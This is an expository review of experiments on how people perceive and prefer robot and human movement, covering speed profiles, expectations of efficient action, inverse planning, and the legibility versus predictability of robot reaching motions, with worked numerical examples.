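The human-like patterns scored about an eighth of a point higher in the first experiment, a difference that was barely statistically significant. In the second, the only significant advantage was that of minimum jerk in pleasantness. A designer who switched from constant speed to a human-like pattern could expect very little extra approval from viewers like these.

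Videos that looked more natural nevertheless tended to be rated as more pleasant. In the second experiment, naturalness ratings accounted for 40 per cent of the variation in how pleasant other people found the human-like videos. Viewers evidently agreed to some extent on which lines moved well, but the speed pattern explained little of that agreement.

A third experiment used a more extreme contrast. Thirty-two people with no art training saw natural, minimum-jerk lines, which slow down at bends as a hand does, and reversed lines, which speed up there. Both kinds varied equally in speed. The viewers found the natural lines more pleasant, and this time the effect was large. They also overestimated how long the reversed movements lasted but judged the natural ones about right. This suggests that natural motion is easier to follow, which may be part of why people like it.

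### Robot arms with a human pattern of speed

Engineers have made a similar comparison with robot arms. They had an industrial arm trace simple figures, either at the robot's usual constant speed or with a lognormal speed pattern, which rises quickly and falls slowly, as a person's does. Among 1,088 people who watched videos online, 60 per cent found the human-like motion friendlier when they saw it second, but only 49 per cent did when they saw it first. When the same people rated single clips out of 10, constant speed scored higher, at 7.5 against 6.4. In another test, 61 people imagined working with a robot arm and were slightly more confident about constant speed, rating it 3.7 out of 5 against 3.4.

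The engineers also asked 118 people to put a finger on the end of the robot's moving arm and follow it. On smaller figures, 42 per cent preferred the human-like speed and 44 per cent the constant one. On a larger figure, 44 per cent preferred the human-like speed and 33 per cent the constant one. The order again made a difference, and it influenced the choice more than the speed pattern did. On the smaller figures, when the constant speed came last, 54 per cent preferred it and 36 per cent preferred the human-like speed. When the constant speed came first, 36 per cent preferred it and 48 per cent preferred the human-like speed.

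*Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories* tested four motions for handing someone an object, a task where the movement should matter because the person has to meet the robot's hand. One was a straight minimum-jerk reach. Two others combined separate minimum-jerk movements for height and horizontal distance, which produces a curve, and the fourth followed an ellipse fitted to human handovers. Each of the 32 participants took a water bottle, a vitamin bottle and a cube from the arm with every motion, and then answered ten questions. None of the questions showed a significant difference between the motions, and many participants said they had noticed no difference. Average ratings for "the motion was natural", for example, ranged only from 5.25 to 5.38 out of 7.

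All four motions were modelled on people, so this result does not show that people are indifferent to human-like motion. Earlier handover experiments cited in the paper compared human-like motion with more mechanical motion and found that people felt safer with the human-like motion or took the object sooner.

The arm was also very slow, taking 4 seconds for a handover that two people complete in about 1.2. By the formula for minimum jerk, slowing a reach that much cuts its squared jerk, summed over the movement, by a factor of about 400, so even a relatively clumsy motion would have looked gentle. Participants began to reach an average of 4.15 to 4.28 seconds after the robot started, depending on the motion, so most of them probably waited until the arm had stopped. They then had little need to predict where it was going, and so little reason to care how it moved.

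### Why the answers differ

The difference between the motions is small, which explains much of the conflict, since people can hardly prefer one pattern consistently if they can't tell it from the other. The engineers who tested the industrial arm also showed 369 people a moving dot and asked whether a person or a machine had made the movement. Viewers correctly identified 55 per cent of the human movements and 53 per cent of the robotic ones, barely better than guessing.

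People clearly prefer smooth motion when the alternative is obviously rough. Hostettler (2024), in *The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements*, showed 930 people online videos of an industrial arm moving smoothly or "nervously" and asked which they preferred. Every group preferred the smooth motion, whether viewers were divided by age, sex, education, region or experience with robots. Men's odds of choosing the nervous arm were 1.66 times women's, but most men still chose the smooth one. Smoothing therefore seems to raise approval most when a motion is visibly rough. Once a motion is fairly smooth, further smoothing raises approval little or, if the virtual-reality result is right, lowers it.

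A robot's appearance may affect how easily people notice differences in the way it moves. In *A Joint Motion Model for Human-Like Robot-Human Handover* (2018), two-thirds of the participants saw no difference between two ways of moving a humanoid robot. With an industrial arm, 40 per cent saw several differences and a further 53 per cent saw strong ones. Nearly everyone found the humanoid's movements more human-like than the arm's. People may have noticed more with the industrial arm because its two motions differed more, rather than because a human shape makes people overlook the details of motion. The two robots have different joints, and the paper explains that moving the industrial arm's joints directly produced a very different motion.

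Hirose and colleagues contrast two earlier studies in which human-like motion improved interaction with a humanoid but not with an industrial arm. If that difference holds, viewers may notice a pattern of motion more easily on one robot but respond to it more on another. To settle this, an experiment would need to use the same motions on bodies that differ only in appearance, and none of these studies did so.

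Physical presence does not reliably bring out a preference either. Hirose and colleagues suggest that virtual reality made the hands seem more real and so led viewers to agree more closely about what was natural. But people who touched the industrial arm or took objects from a robot had no clear favourite. In *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving*, Schulz, Holthaus and colleagues (2020) had people tidy up in a home alongside a robot that moved either with the usual linear speed profile or with "slow in, slow out", an animators' technique in which motion starts and stops gradually. Average scores on a standard set of questionnaires about the robot did not differ significantly. By contrast, *A New Human-Likeness and Comfort Index for Robot Movements Along Prescribed Paths* reports that in three sets of experiments with 68 people, comfort broadly followed a measure of how human-like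 the robot's speed was. The measure rates a range of motions, which may reveal a trend that a comparison of two similar ones would miss.

People may also respond to a pattern of motion without liking it. In *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (2025), participants took a peg from a robot arm that moved with one of four speed patterns. They started moving later when the arm's acceleration was constant than with the other three patterns. They picked up the peg faster when the arm had moved with minimum jerk or at constant speed, and their hands took the straightest path after constant speed, so minimum jerk was not the best on every measure. A questionnaire about liking could have missed these effects. An engineer who sees people coordinate better with a robot might also wrongly assume that they prefer it.

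People's comparisons of smooth and nervous arm movements would give a reward model strong evidence against visible roughness. Comparisons of lognormal and constant speeds would give it mostly noise, and if the clips were not shown in random order, it might learn people's tendency to choose the last one.

### Different people, different tasks

Hostettler's viewers were almost evenly divided between a fast and a slow arm because they had opposite tastes. About 57 per cent of men chose the fast one and 57 per cent of women the slow one, and people over 30 leaned towards slow while younger people leaned slightly towards fast. These differences are small, so most of the disagreement is between people of the same sex or age group.

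At the University of Massachusetts Lowell, Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera studied such differences by letting people adjust a robot's motion to their own taste. In the main study, twenty users demonstrated a household task, such as putting dishes into a dishwasher, and then explored different versions of the motion through an interface. The versions came from a Pareto front, a set of options in which none can improve on one objective without getting worse on another. For example, one version might be smoother while another stayed closer to the demonstration. The robot then estimated the user's preference and tried to apply it to a new task, such as closing the dishwasher.

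*Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration* (2026), a summary of the research by its publisher, ELSP, reports no overall preference for human-like motion. Preferences varied by person and by task, and the amount of smoothness users wanted differed significantly between tasks. Users wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had in their own demonstrations, like the students in the driving simulator, who wanted a car that drove more cautiously than they did. Some of the roughness in the demonstrations may have come from how awkward it is to demonstrate a task to a robot, so this does not show that people dislike the way they normally move.

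The study covered only short tasks and a single kind of robot arm. Its users shared a general wish for smooth motion, which agrees with the results for nervous arms and wobbling hands. They differed in how much smoothness they wanted and what they would give up for it. A robot that had learned how someone likes plates put into the dishwasher would still need that person's guidance on closing the door.

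## Interrupted reaches: the expectation that actions waste no effort

A hand can move smoothly and still take a pointless detour. Someone who lifts an arm high above an empty table to reach an apple looks odd, but the same movement looks sensible if there is a lamp in the way. Measures of jerk or speed cannot capture this difference, because only the surroundings have changed.

In *Perceptual teleology*, Hudson, McDonough and colleagues (2018) tested whether people's expectation of efficient movement affects what they see. They filmed an actor reaching across a table for an object such as an apple or a stapler. In some films the hand went straight to the object, and in others it rose over an obstacle. They then edited the films, adding an obstacle in the path of the straight reaches and erasing the one beneath the arched reaches. Every movement therefore had an efficient and an inefficient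 version, which differed only in whether the obstacle was there.

The hand vanished partway through each reach, and viewers touched the screen where they had last seen the tip of the index finger. When a moving object disappears, people tend to misjudge its last position, shifting it in the direction they expected it to go, so their errors can be used to infer their expectations.

Viewers touched too low on average in every condition, so the evidence is the difference between conditions. When an arched reach passed over nothing, they touched 19.7 pixels too low, compared with 11.0 when it passed over an obstacle. When a straight reach was heading for an obstacle, they touched 12.0 pixels too low, compared with 17.7 when the way was clear. Touches for the inefficient reaches were therefore shifted towards the efficient path, down for arched reaches and up for straight ones. The shifts were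 less than 1 per cent of the screen's height. As multiples of the standard deviation (Cohen's d), they were 0.47 for arched reaches and 0.44 for straight ones, close to what psychologists conventionally call a medium effect.

The 85 viewers were in three groups. One was told just to watch, another to say before each reach whether there was an obstacle, and the third to say whether the hand should go straight or over. McDonough and Bach (2023), in *Expectations of efficient actions bias social perception*, repeated the experiment online with 133 people, who used a mouse instead of a touch screen. The effect sizes in the table are partial eta squared, the share of the variation in people's responses that the shift explains once other effects are set aside.

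| Task before each reach | Viewers, 2018 | Effect, 2018 | Viewers, online | Effect, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.55 | 44 | 0.11 |
| Report any obstacle | 27 | 0.63 | 49 | 0.32 |
| Predict the path | 28 | 0.68 | 40 | 0.44 |

The shift appeared in all six groups and grew as viewers thought more about the obstacle or the path. In each study, though, one of the two increases narrowly missed statistical significance. The online effects were weaker, especially for people who only watched. Both researchers had worked on the original, so a replication by another laboratory would be stronger evidence.

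Hudson and colleagues ran three further experiments to rule out other explanations. When a motionless shape replaced the hand, the obstacle made no difference, so obstacles do not simply attract people's fingers. The bias remained when viewers pressed a button to say whether a marker was in the same place as the vanished fingertip, so it does not come from pointing. Showing flickering visual noise immediately after the hand vanished cut the bias to about a third of its size, which suggests that it arises partly in vision. McDonough and Bach leave open how much comes from the visual system and how much from reasoning about what the actor intends.

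These experiments measure what viewers expected, not what they approved of, because the viewers never said whether a reach looked right. If anything, the bias should make a slightly wasteful movement look less wasteful than it was.

The expectation does not require a human body. *Cues to intention bias action perception toward the most efficient trajectory* (McDonough, Hudson and Bach, 2019) replaced the hand with a ball for some of its 82 viewers. The bias appeared with the hand (an effect of 0.60) and with a ball that copied the hand's motion (0.45), but there was no significant bias with a ball that moved in a straight line at constant speed (0.05). The two balls differed in both path and speed, so either could be responsible. People might therefore expect efficiency less strongly from a machine that moves in an obviously mechanical way than from one that moves like a person.

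### The principle of rational action

The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed that this expectation is one of the first tools people use to understand behaviour. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) describes their principle of rational action, by which observers assume that actions achieve goals "by the most efficient means available". To apply the principle, an observer relates the action to a goal and to the physical constraints of the situation, without needing to think about what the agent believes or wants. Gergely and Csibra therefore thought that one-year-olds could do it.

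*Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) describes the best-known experiment. Infants watched a small circle repeatedly jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle, until they were used to it. The researchers then removed the rectangle. The infants looked longer when the small circle made its familiar jump than when it took a new, straight route. They apparently expected the circle to take the shorter way once it could, since novelty alone should have made them look longer at the straight route.

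Infants can also use the principle to infer things they have not seen. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) summarises two experiments that show this. In a 2003 experiment, infants saw an agent jump and land behind a screen, and inferred that the screen hid an obstacle. In a 2017 experiment, infants inferred which of two objects an agent preferred from how much effort it was willing to make to reach each one.

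### Working back from an action to its reasons

In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation called inverse planning. The observer imagines how an agent would plan its actions, and infers from an action the goals or beliefs that would have made it a good plan. Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues later described the everyday theory behind such judgements as a naive (that is, untaught) utility calculus, in which people assume that others weigh the rewards of an action against its costs.

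A common formula for the probability that an agent chooses action a is

P(a) ∝ exp(β[R(a) − C(a)]),

where R(a) is the reward the action brings, C(a) is its cost to the agent, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the best option. The probabilities of all the available actions must add up to 1. With two options, the formula becomes the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model, but it describes the agent's choice as the viewer imagines it and not the viewer's choice between two clips.

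*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who walks past other food trucks to reach a Mexican one. Suppose that a Korean truck is one minute away and the Mexican truck three, that each minute of walking reduces the value of a choice by one unit, and that β is 1. A viewer thinks it equally likely that Alice values Mexican food four units more than Korean food or that she likes both the same. If she prefers Mexican food, walking on is worth 4 − 2 = 2 units more than stopping, and she will walk on with probability 0.88. If she likes both the same, walking on is worth 2 units less, and the probability is 0.12. Having seen her walk on, the viewer should be 0.88/(0.88 + 0.12), or 88 per cent, sure that she prefers Mexican food. If the trucks had been equally close, choosing the Mexican one would have taken no extra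 effort. The two probabilities would then have been 0.98 and 0.5, and the viewer would be only 66 per cent sure.

Inverse planning explains how people interpret an action, and it can also supply a cost function for judging one. Shu and colleagues built a planning model that infers an agent's likely costs and rewards from earlier videos and predicts its path in a new one. It scores surprise as the average distance between the predicted path and the actual one. They compared these scores with surprise ratings from 300 adults, who watched videos of animated balls, cones and cubes crossing walls, ramps and gaps. The inefficient or inconsistent version of a video always had a higher average surprise rating than the other version. Individual viewers ranked the two versions correctly 91 per cent of the time, and the model did so 96 per cent of the time.

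A neural network with no built-in knowledge of planning scored 90 per cent on the kinds of video it had trained on. It scored 65 per cent on a kind left out of its training, compared with 94 per cent for the planning model.

The planning model made its worst mistakes with low walls. It sometimes predicted that an agent would go round a wall that the agent then jumped over, because it had learned the wrong value for the effort of jumping. Predicting which path a viewer expects requires knowing what the viewer counts as effort. Roboticists face the same problem when they calculate the path people expect from a robot arm.

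### What viewers count as effort

A longer path usually takes more time, and covering it in the same time takes more speed, so it is hard to tell whether people judge effort by path length, time or speed. Székely and Michael (2023), in *Perceiving others’ cognitive effort through movement*, separated the three as far as they could for mental effort. In two online experiments, 462 people watched asterisks appear on a screen as someone supposedly typed the answer to a captcha, a string of blurry letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. Participants never saw the letters, and after each video they rated the typist's effort from 1 to 7.

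In the first experiment, with 259 people, viewers gave higher ratings to slower typing and to longer strings. But longer strings also took longer to type, so time could explain both results. When typing took eight seconds, the median rating was 4 for a three-character string and 3 for a ten-character string. In the second experiment, 203 people saw strings that took 8.7, 13.5 or 17.5 seconds, with twice as many characters in the fast version as in the slow one. Longer times again raised the ratings, but the number of characters and the typing speed had no consistent effect.

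Time was therefore the only reliable sign of effort, at least for this task. Székely and Michael point out that a long pause might have suggested that the person had stopped trying. The result also doesn't show whether viewers approve of effort. Slow work can look careful or incompetent, and readers may face the same ambiguity when they judge the effort behind a written report.

People also use speed to judge how sure someone is. In *Inferring subjective states through the observation of actions* (Patel, Fleming and Kilner, 2012), people decided which of two images contained an odd pattern, moved a marble into one of two holes to give their answer, and rated their confidence. They moved faster when they were more confident. Thirteen of them then watched clips of two other people doing the task and rated those people's confidence. Every clip started 0.3 seconds before the hand moved, so viewers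 could not judge by how long the person had hesitated. They still gave higher ratings to faster movements, and their ratings matched the filmed people's own ratings better than chance.

Patel and colleagues argue that viewers judged the actors against their own habits. Of the 13 viewers, ten rated the actors as more confident than themselves, and eight of those ten moved more slowly than the actors did. The other three rated the actors as less confident than themselves, and all three moved faster. The argument fits 11 of the 13 cases, but the pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that slow movers were also less confident. They would therefore have rated the actors above themselves even if every viewer had given the actors the same score.

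Viewers whose own speed varied more strongly with their confidence also inferred more from the actors' speed (R² = 0.37). This second result is harder to explain away than the first, though it might partly reflect how widely each person used the rating scale. If the argument is right, a robot arm moving at one fixed speed could look hesitant to a viewer who moves quickly and confident to one who moves slowly.

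### Social costs

The shortest way through a crowded room may involve squeezing past strangers. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the cost of an action into physical effort and social discomfort:

C(a) = effort(a) + risk(a) × (1 − I)^γ.

Risk is how much the action exposes people to each other, for instance by touch or shared saliva. The intimacy of their relationship, I, ranges from 0 to 1, and γ controls how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort.

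Suppose two people have one burrito, and γ is 1. Biting it in turn takes no effort but has a risk of 5, while fetching a knife takes 2 units of effort and reduces the risk to 1. For colleagues with an intimacy of 0.2, the total of effort and weighted risk is 5 × 0.8 = 4 for biting and 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 for fetching the knife, so fetching it is sensible. For a couple with an intimacy of 0.9, the totals are 0.5 and 2.1, so fetching the knife would waste effort.

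In six experiments, 1,554 people read short stories of this kind and judged how much the pair wanted something, how close they were or how hard the alternative was. Readers took sharing food as stronger evidence that two people wanted the food when their relationship was formal than when they were a close couple. In the first two experiments, the model's predictions correlated with readers' average judgements at 0.99, while a version without the discomfort term hardly distinguished between relationships. The correlation is for averages over many readers, and a language model supplied the alternative actions and estimated their effort and risk. Because the stories were written, the experiments do not show how viewers would weigh crowding against distance when watching a robot move. The museum tours offer a hint, since most viewers found the longer route, which kept further from the walls,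 more comfortable than the shortest one.

### When people miss the waste, or do not mind it

Some viewers fail to notice inefficiency at all. In *Children do not distinguish efficient from inefficient actions during observation*, Ossmy, Han and colleagues (2021) showed 22 children aged three to five and 22 adults videos of people picking up a hammer to pound a peg. The handle pointed away from the hand the person was going to use. Some people started with an underhand grip, which let them hammer comfortably, while others used the usual overhand grip and had to hammer awkwardly. Children of this age typically make that mistake themselves.

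The researchers recorded the viewers' gaze, pupil size and brain activity. A computer could use gaze to identify which grip a viewer was watching for all 22 adults but only 6 of the children. Adults' pupils widened more after the awkward grip, but children's did not. The brain recordings distinguished the two grips in every adult but in none of the children.

Ossmy and colleagues conclude that people need some skill at an action to see whether it is efficient. That is hard to reconcile with the infants who watched jumping circles, and with other experiments, cited by Hudson and colleagues, in which infants made sense of movements that no human body could make. The children with the hammer also looked less at the hand and the handle, and the study did not test how they would have gripped it themselves. Perhaps the main difference is the task. A jump over nothing is visibly longer than a straight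 line, but a bad grip looks wasteful only to someone thinking ahead to the hammering. Like these children, an adult watching an unfamiliar machine may notice a long path but not a poor first step.

People also watch a lot of movement that is not an efficient way to get anything, such as dance and ritual, which are common all over the world (Schachner and Carey, 2013). Under the principle of rational action, inefficiency is evidence against a supposed goal, so someone watching a dancer cross a stage should conclude that the dancer is not just trying to reach the other side. The principle could still hold if the movement itself is the goal. But if viewers can always assume that, almost any behaviour is efficient for some goal, and the principle predicts little. It makes firm predictions only when the viewer already knows the goal from something else, such as an instruction or an object within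 reach.

### Detours with hidden reasons

Even a viewer who knows the goal may not see everything that stands in the way. In the edited films of arched reaches, for example, the actor did reach over an obstacle, and the movement looked inefficient only because the researchers had erased the obstacle. A camera that leaves an obstacle out of the picture has the same effect.

Viewers could infer that something is hidden, as the infants did. Shu and colleagues tested adults on a similar problem, in which a screen hid the middle of an agent's curved path and then fell. In 92 per cent of comparisons, an individual viewer was more surprised when the screen had hidden nothing that justified the detour. But the screen made it obvious that part of the scene was hidden, whereas an ordinary video clip gives no sign that anything is missing.

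Without that warning, the judgment depends on what the viewer already thinks of the agent. Suppose a robot swerves on a floor that looks empty. A faulty sensor would cause this, and so would a wet patch too faint for the camera to show. A viewer who thinks faults are ten times as common as invisible wet patches will conclude that a fault is ten times as likely to be the cause. Someone who trusts the robot may conclude the opposite from the same clip, even though both viewers want the robot to be efficient and disagree only about the facts.

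This matters for preference learning because a pairwise choice records which clip a viewer preferred but not the belief behind the preference. If most viewers prefer the clip in which the robot drives straight on, the reward model will learn to penalise swerving, and a robot trained on it may drive through wet patches. Marking the wet patch on the video would prevent this, if whoever prepares the clips knows it is there.

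## A robot reaching for one of two objects: expected motion and clear motion

A detour that isn't needed to avoid an obstacle can help someone watching a robot, because it may show where the robot is going. Suppose a cup and a bottle stand close together on a table. If the robot's hand heads straight for the bottle, it also moves towards the cup for most of the way, so someone across the table cannot tell which one it will pick up. If the hand first swings out to the bottle's side, away from the cup, the person knows sooner, but the path is longer.

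Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that predictability and legibility are different properties and often conflict, although roboticists used to assume that motion people expect would also make the robot's purpose clear. A motion is predictable if it matches what a viewer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets a viewer infer the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this with handwriting. People write a diary in their everyday hand, which is what a friend would expect to find in it, but they write more carefully when someone else has to read a note.

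### From a path to a guess about the goal

The model is based on the principle of rational action, and a cost function C defines what counts as efficient. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest C. C represents what the viewer expects the robot to minimise, which may differ from what its engineers programmed it to minimise.

A path slightly longer than the best one would hardly astonish anybody. The model therefore allows every path ξ, but makes costly ones exponentially less likely:

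P(ξ) ∝ exp(−C(ξ)).

Now suppose the viewer has seen the hand move from its start S to a point Q. Bayes' rule, which describes how to update beliefs on new evidence, turns this partial path into a probability for each goal G. It multiplies how likely G seemed beforehand by how likely a robot heading for G would be to start this way. Calculating that likelihood exactly would mean adding up every possible path to G, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each sum by its cheapest path. The result is

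P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[C(path so far) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)]),

where V_G(Q) is the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G. The expression in square brackets is the extra cost of reaching G by this route instead of directly. The probabilities of all the goals must add up to 1.

The simplest choice for C is path length, which *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) still uses with this formula. For example, a hand starts at (0, 0), with one object at (2, 10) on the right and another at (−2, 10) on the left. Each object is 10.20 units away, and they are equally likely to be the target before the hand moves. Halfway along the straight path to the right-hand object, at (1, 5), the hand has covered 5.10 units and has 5.10 left, so the extra length is zero. The left-hand object is 5.83 units away, so reaching it by this route would add 5.10 + 5.83 − 10.20 = 0.73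 units. The two scores are exp(0) = 1 and exp(−0.73) = 0.481, so the right-hand object has a probability of 1/1.481, or 0.68.

If the hand instead bends outwards through (3, 5), it has travelled 5.83 units by then and has 5.10 left to reach the right-hand object. The whole path is 10.93 units long, which is 0.73 units, or 7 per cent, longer than the straight one. The left-hand object is 7.07 units from (3, 5), so going there would take 2.70 units more than a straight path to it. The scores are 0.481 for the right-hand object and 0.067 for the left, which give the right-hand object a probability of 0.88. A viewer who already knew the goal would think the bent path only about half as likely as the straight one.

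Legibility is the average probability of the true goal G* over the whole motion, with more weight on early moments:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, where f(t) = T − t

and T is the duration. Three moments are enough for a rough version of this average. If the hand moves up the table at a steady rate, the weights at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1.

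| Path | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three-quarters of the way | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Bent | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

How much expected motion and clear motion conflict depends on the scene. When the objects are far apart, a straight path soon reveals the goal, and the robot gains little by bending it. With three objects in a row, the clearest path to the middle one is straight, because a bend to either side would suggest the object on that side.

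### What viewers expected of HERB

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the model on 432 people recruited online. The videos showed a dot, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB and a human. Each reached for one of two objects placed close together, once along a path the model scored as more predictable and once along a path it scored as more legible. To remove other clues, the researchers matched the timing and finger movements of HERB's two reaches and cropped out the human's head so that viewers could not follow the eyes.

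Some viewers, who knew the goal, drew the path they expected, then watched a video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched. On average, they rated the predictable path 0.8 points higher, but the choice of path explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings. The difference was clear for the dot. The paper also reports it for the human, but the printed p-value, 0.28, would not be significant and may be a misprint. For HERB, viewers found the bent path at least as close to what they had expected as the predictable one, and their drawings were split between straight lines and paths that resembled the bent one.

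To find out why, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people, none with a technical background, how they thought HERB would reach for the object. All five imagined different motions:

- One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object.
- Another also expected it to come in from the side, because a robot would be more careful than a person.
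- A third thought the arm was too stiff for a natural reach and would move one joint at a time, along two straight lines.
- One expected HERB to grasp the bottle from above, which seemed to suit its hand better.
- One thought it would push against the other object for support.

Other viewers, who did not know the goal, stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it. Dragan and Srinivasa gave no points for a wrong guess and more points for a correct guess the earlier it came. The legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing at random times would have averaged 2.5. This effect was also small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation. It was weakest for the human reacher, whose viewers usually guessed correctly but took longer to answer. Perhaps people have such firm expectations of human reaches that even a slight oddity makes them hesitate.

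HERB's bent path therefore made the goal clearer without seeming less expected. The model had predicted a trade-off between the two because its C favoured direct motion, but many of HERB's viewers evidently used a different C.

### When exaggeration stops helping

To produce legible motion, Dragan and Srinivasa's program starts with the expected path and repeatedly bends it in whatever direction raises the legibility score. The result resembles exaggeration, a standard animation technique, although nobody programmed it in. But with two goals, the score never stops rising, however far the path bends. In the worked example, a hand that swung out to (10, 5) would give the right-hand object a probability of 0.97, even though the path would be twice as long as the straight one. The distance already covered counts equally against both objects, so it cancels out when they are compared.

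A real viewer can also conclude that the robot is broken or wants something else. Suppose we add a third possibility, "neither object", and give it a score of 0.05 whatever the robot does. The probability of the right-hand object is then 0.65 on the straight path at (1, 5) and 0.80 on the bent path at (3, 5), but almost zero at (10, 5), where "neither object" is far more probable.

Dragan and Srinivasa kept the formula but put a ceiling on C, as they had proposed in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013). They call the paths below the ceiling a trust region, because the model can be trusted only there. To find the right ceiling, they showed 320 people a dot following one of seven paths, ranging from straight to very exaggerated, and got 297 usable answers. The ceiling started at 10 and doubled up to 320. Legibility, measured by how early people guessed correctly, rose until the ceiling reached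 40 and then levelled off. This time the choice of path explained about 20 per cent of the variation.

Legibility did not show the expected decline at the most exaggerated paths, apparently because of how the researchers had measured it. Most people who saw the most exaggerated path either guessed almost at once or waited until the dot arrived, so the measure missed any confusion in between. In a follow-up with 90 people, the researchers showed only the first half of each path and asked for a guess and a confidence rating. Confidence in the correct object was highest for the ceiling of 40, and lower for both the straight path and the ceiling of 320. People who saw the most exaggerated path were also significantly more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object.

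Like the reward model for the spoon-feeding robot, the legibility score was a reasonable guide to ordinary behaviour but a poor guide to the extreme behaviour produced by maximising it. Obstacles add a further risk, as in one computed example where the program moved the hand closer to an obstacle than a viewer would expect because that side of the obstacle made the goal clearer.

### Can people learn a robot's cost function?

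If a robot's C differs from the viewer's, the viewer might learn it by watching. Dragan and Srinivasa tested this online with 25 people in *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014). For each of six table arrangements, participants imagined how the robot HERB would reach for a bottle, then picked which of three videos matched the motion they expected, or answered "none". They then watched 13 examples of HERB reaching for bottles in different places and took the test again.

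In this experiment, HERB's cost function combined short paths with a safe distance from obstacles. People picked HERB's real motion 62 per cent of the time before seeing the examples and 77 per cent afterwards. Choosing at random among the three videos would give 33 per cent. They did best, at 84 per cent, on arrangements they had seen in the examples. They did not improve for bottles at the edges of the table, which the examples had left out.

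Another 24 people watched HERB move under a less natural cost function, which made it use its shoulder more and its wrist less than a person would. Their accuracy rose from 34 to 48 per cent. When the test included the more natural reach as an alternative, 48 per cent still chose it, and only 43 per cent chose the motion they had just studied. People who watched 21 training examples did no better than those who watched 13, and people who watched 29 did worse.

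In the experiments on moving dots, examples of constant speed did nothing to remove the illusion. Here, examples changed people's expectations within an hour, but mostly when the robot already moved roughly as they expected. Engineers therefore cannot choose any C and rely on people getting used to it, at least not with training this short.

Being able to predict a robot also made people bolder. Dragan and Srinivasa asked 16 people to stand as close to HERB as they could while feeling sure that its arm would not hit them. After seeing the examples, they stood about 19 centimetres closer on average, and eight of them stood too close to be safe. Their stated comfort barely changed, from 6.52 to 6.56 out of 7, perhaps because it was already near the top of the scale. Motion that people find slightly hard to predict may sometimes be safer, because it keeps them at a distance.

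### Making tea with a robot

People watching a video of a robot have little at stake. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with the robot HERB. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and fetch ingredients from bins of the same colour. Each person worked with predictable, legible and "functional" motion. Functional motion merely reached the cup without hitting anything, and its winding path sometimes seemed to lead to the wrong cup. The researchers deliberately picked the least legible of several functional paths, so functional motion is usually better than it was in this comparison.

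The important test was an order for which the possible cups stood close together. People identified the right cup 33 per cent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. The time to complete the order did not fall significantly, partly because some people looked back at the robot to check their guess. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible motion. Functional motion did worst on nearly every measure, though one person liked it best. Some people thought the functional motion meant that the robot was searching for a cup or trying to trick them.

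When people rated predictability, they surprisingly tended to say that the legible motion was closer to what they had expected. A few described the straighter, predictable motion as inefficient or wrongly remembered it starting towards the other cup. Dragan and colleagues suggest that people rationalised, mistaking the motion that had helped them for the one they would have predicted. The researchers then showed videos of both motions to 16 people online who were not making tea with the robot, and about 70 per cent of their choices for "what I expected" were the predictable motion. Unlike the first group, these people did not meet the robot in person, so the task may not fully explain the difference. Even so, answers to a question about expectation can evidently reflect how useful a motion was, so a researcher who wants to measure expectation should ask before the viewer has had to rely on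 the robot.

### Ten formulas and many viewpoints

Researchers usually test a legibility formula by using it to generate a path and comparing that path with an ordinary one. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, instead designed eight motions of a robot arm by hand and asked 640 people to guess which of three objects it was reaching for. Each person saw one motion, first stopped at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, then in full. The researchers compared the share of correct guesses with the scores from ten formulas, including Dragan's.

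Most of the correlations were around 0.5 in size, and some had the wrong sign. Even 0.5 may overstate how well the formulas measure clarity. People guess better as the hand nears an object, so any score that rises during a reach will correlate with their accuracy to some extent, even if it doesn't distinguish clear paths from unclear ones. The formulas with the wrong sign penalised long paths, so they gave lower scores to the longer clips that people found easier. The one formula that did much better uses people's guesses as an input, so it takes as much work as asking them.

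In another test, 102 people saw two simulated motions from three angles. Dragan's formula wrongly rated the straight path as more legible. This is weak evidence against the formula, because a formula that ranks only two motions can hardly be partly right. The test was more useful for showing that the viewing angle changed how often people guessed correctly, while most of the formulas gave a motion the same score from every angle. A bend that is obvious from above may be invisible to someone sitting in line with it.

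### How clear a robot should be

Recent systems can adjust how legible a robot's motion is. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) describes a motion generator with a setting that runs from deliberately ambiguous to very clear. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026), the robot bends its path only when another object lies in a zone where viewers might confuse it with the target, and otherwise moves efficiently. Both teams evaluated their systems with computed scores, so the results show that robots can produce such motion, but not that people read it as intended.

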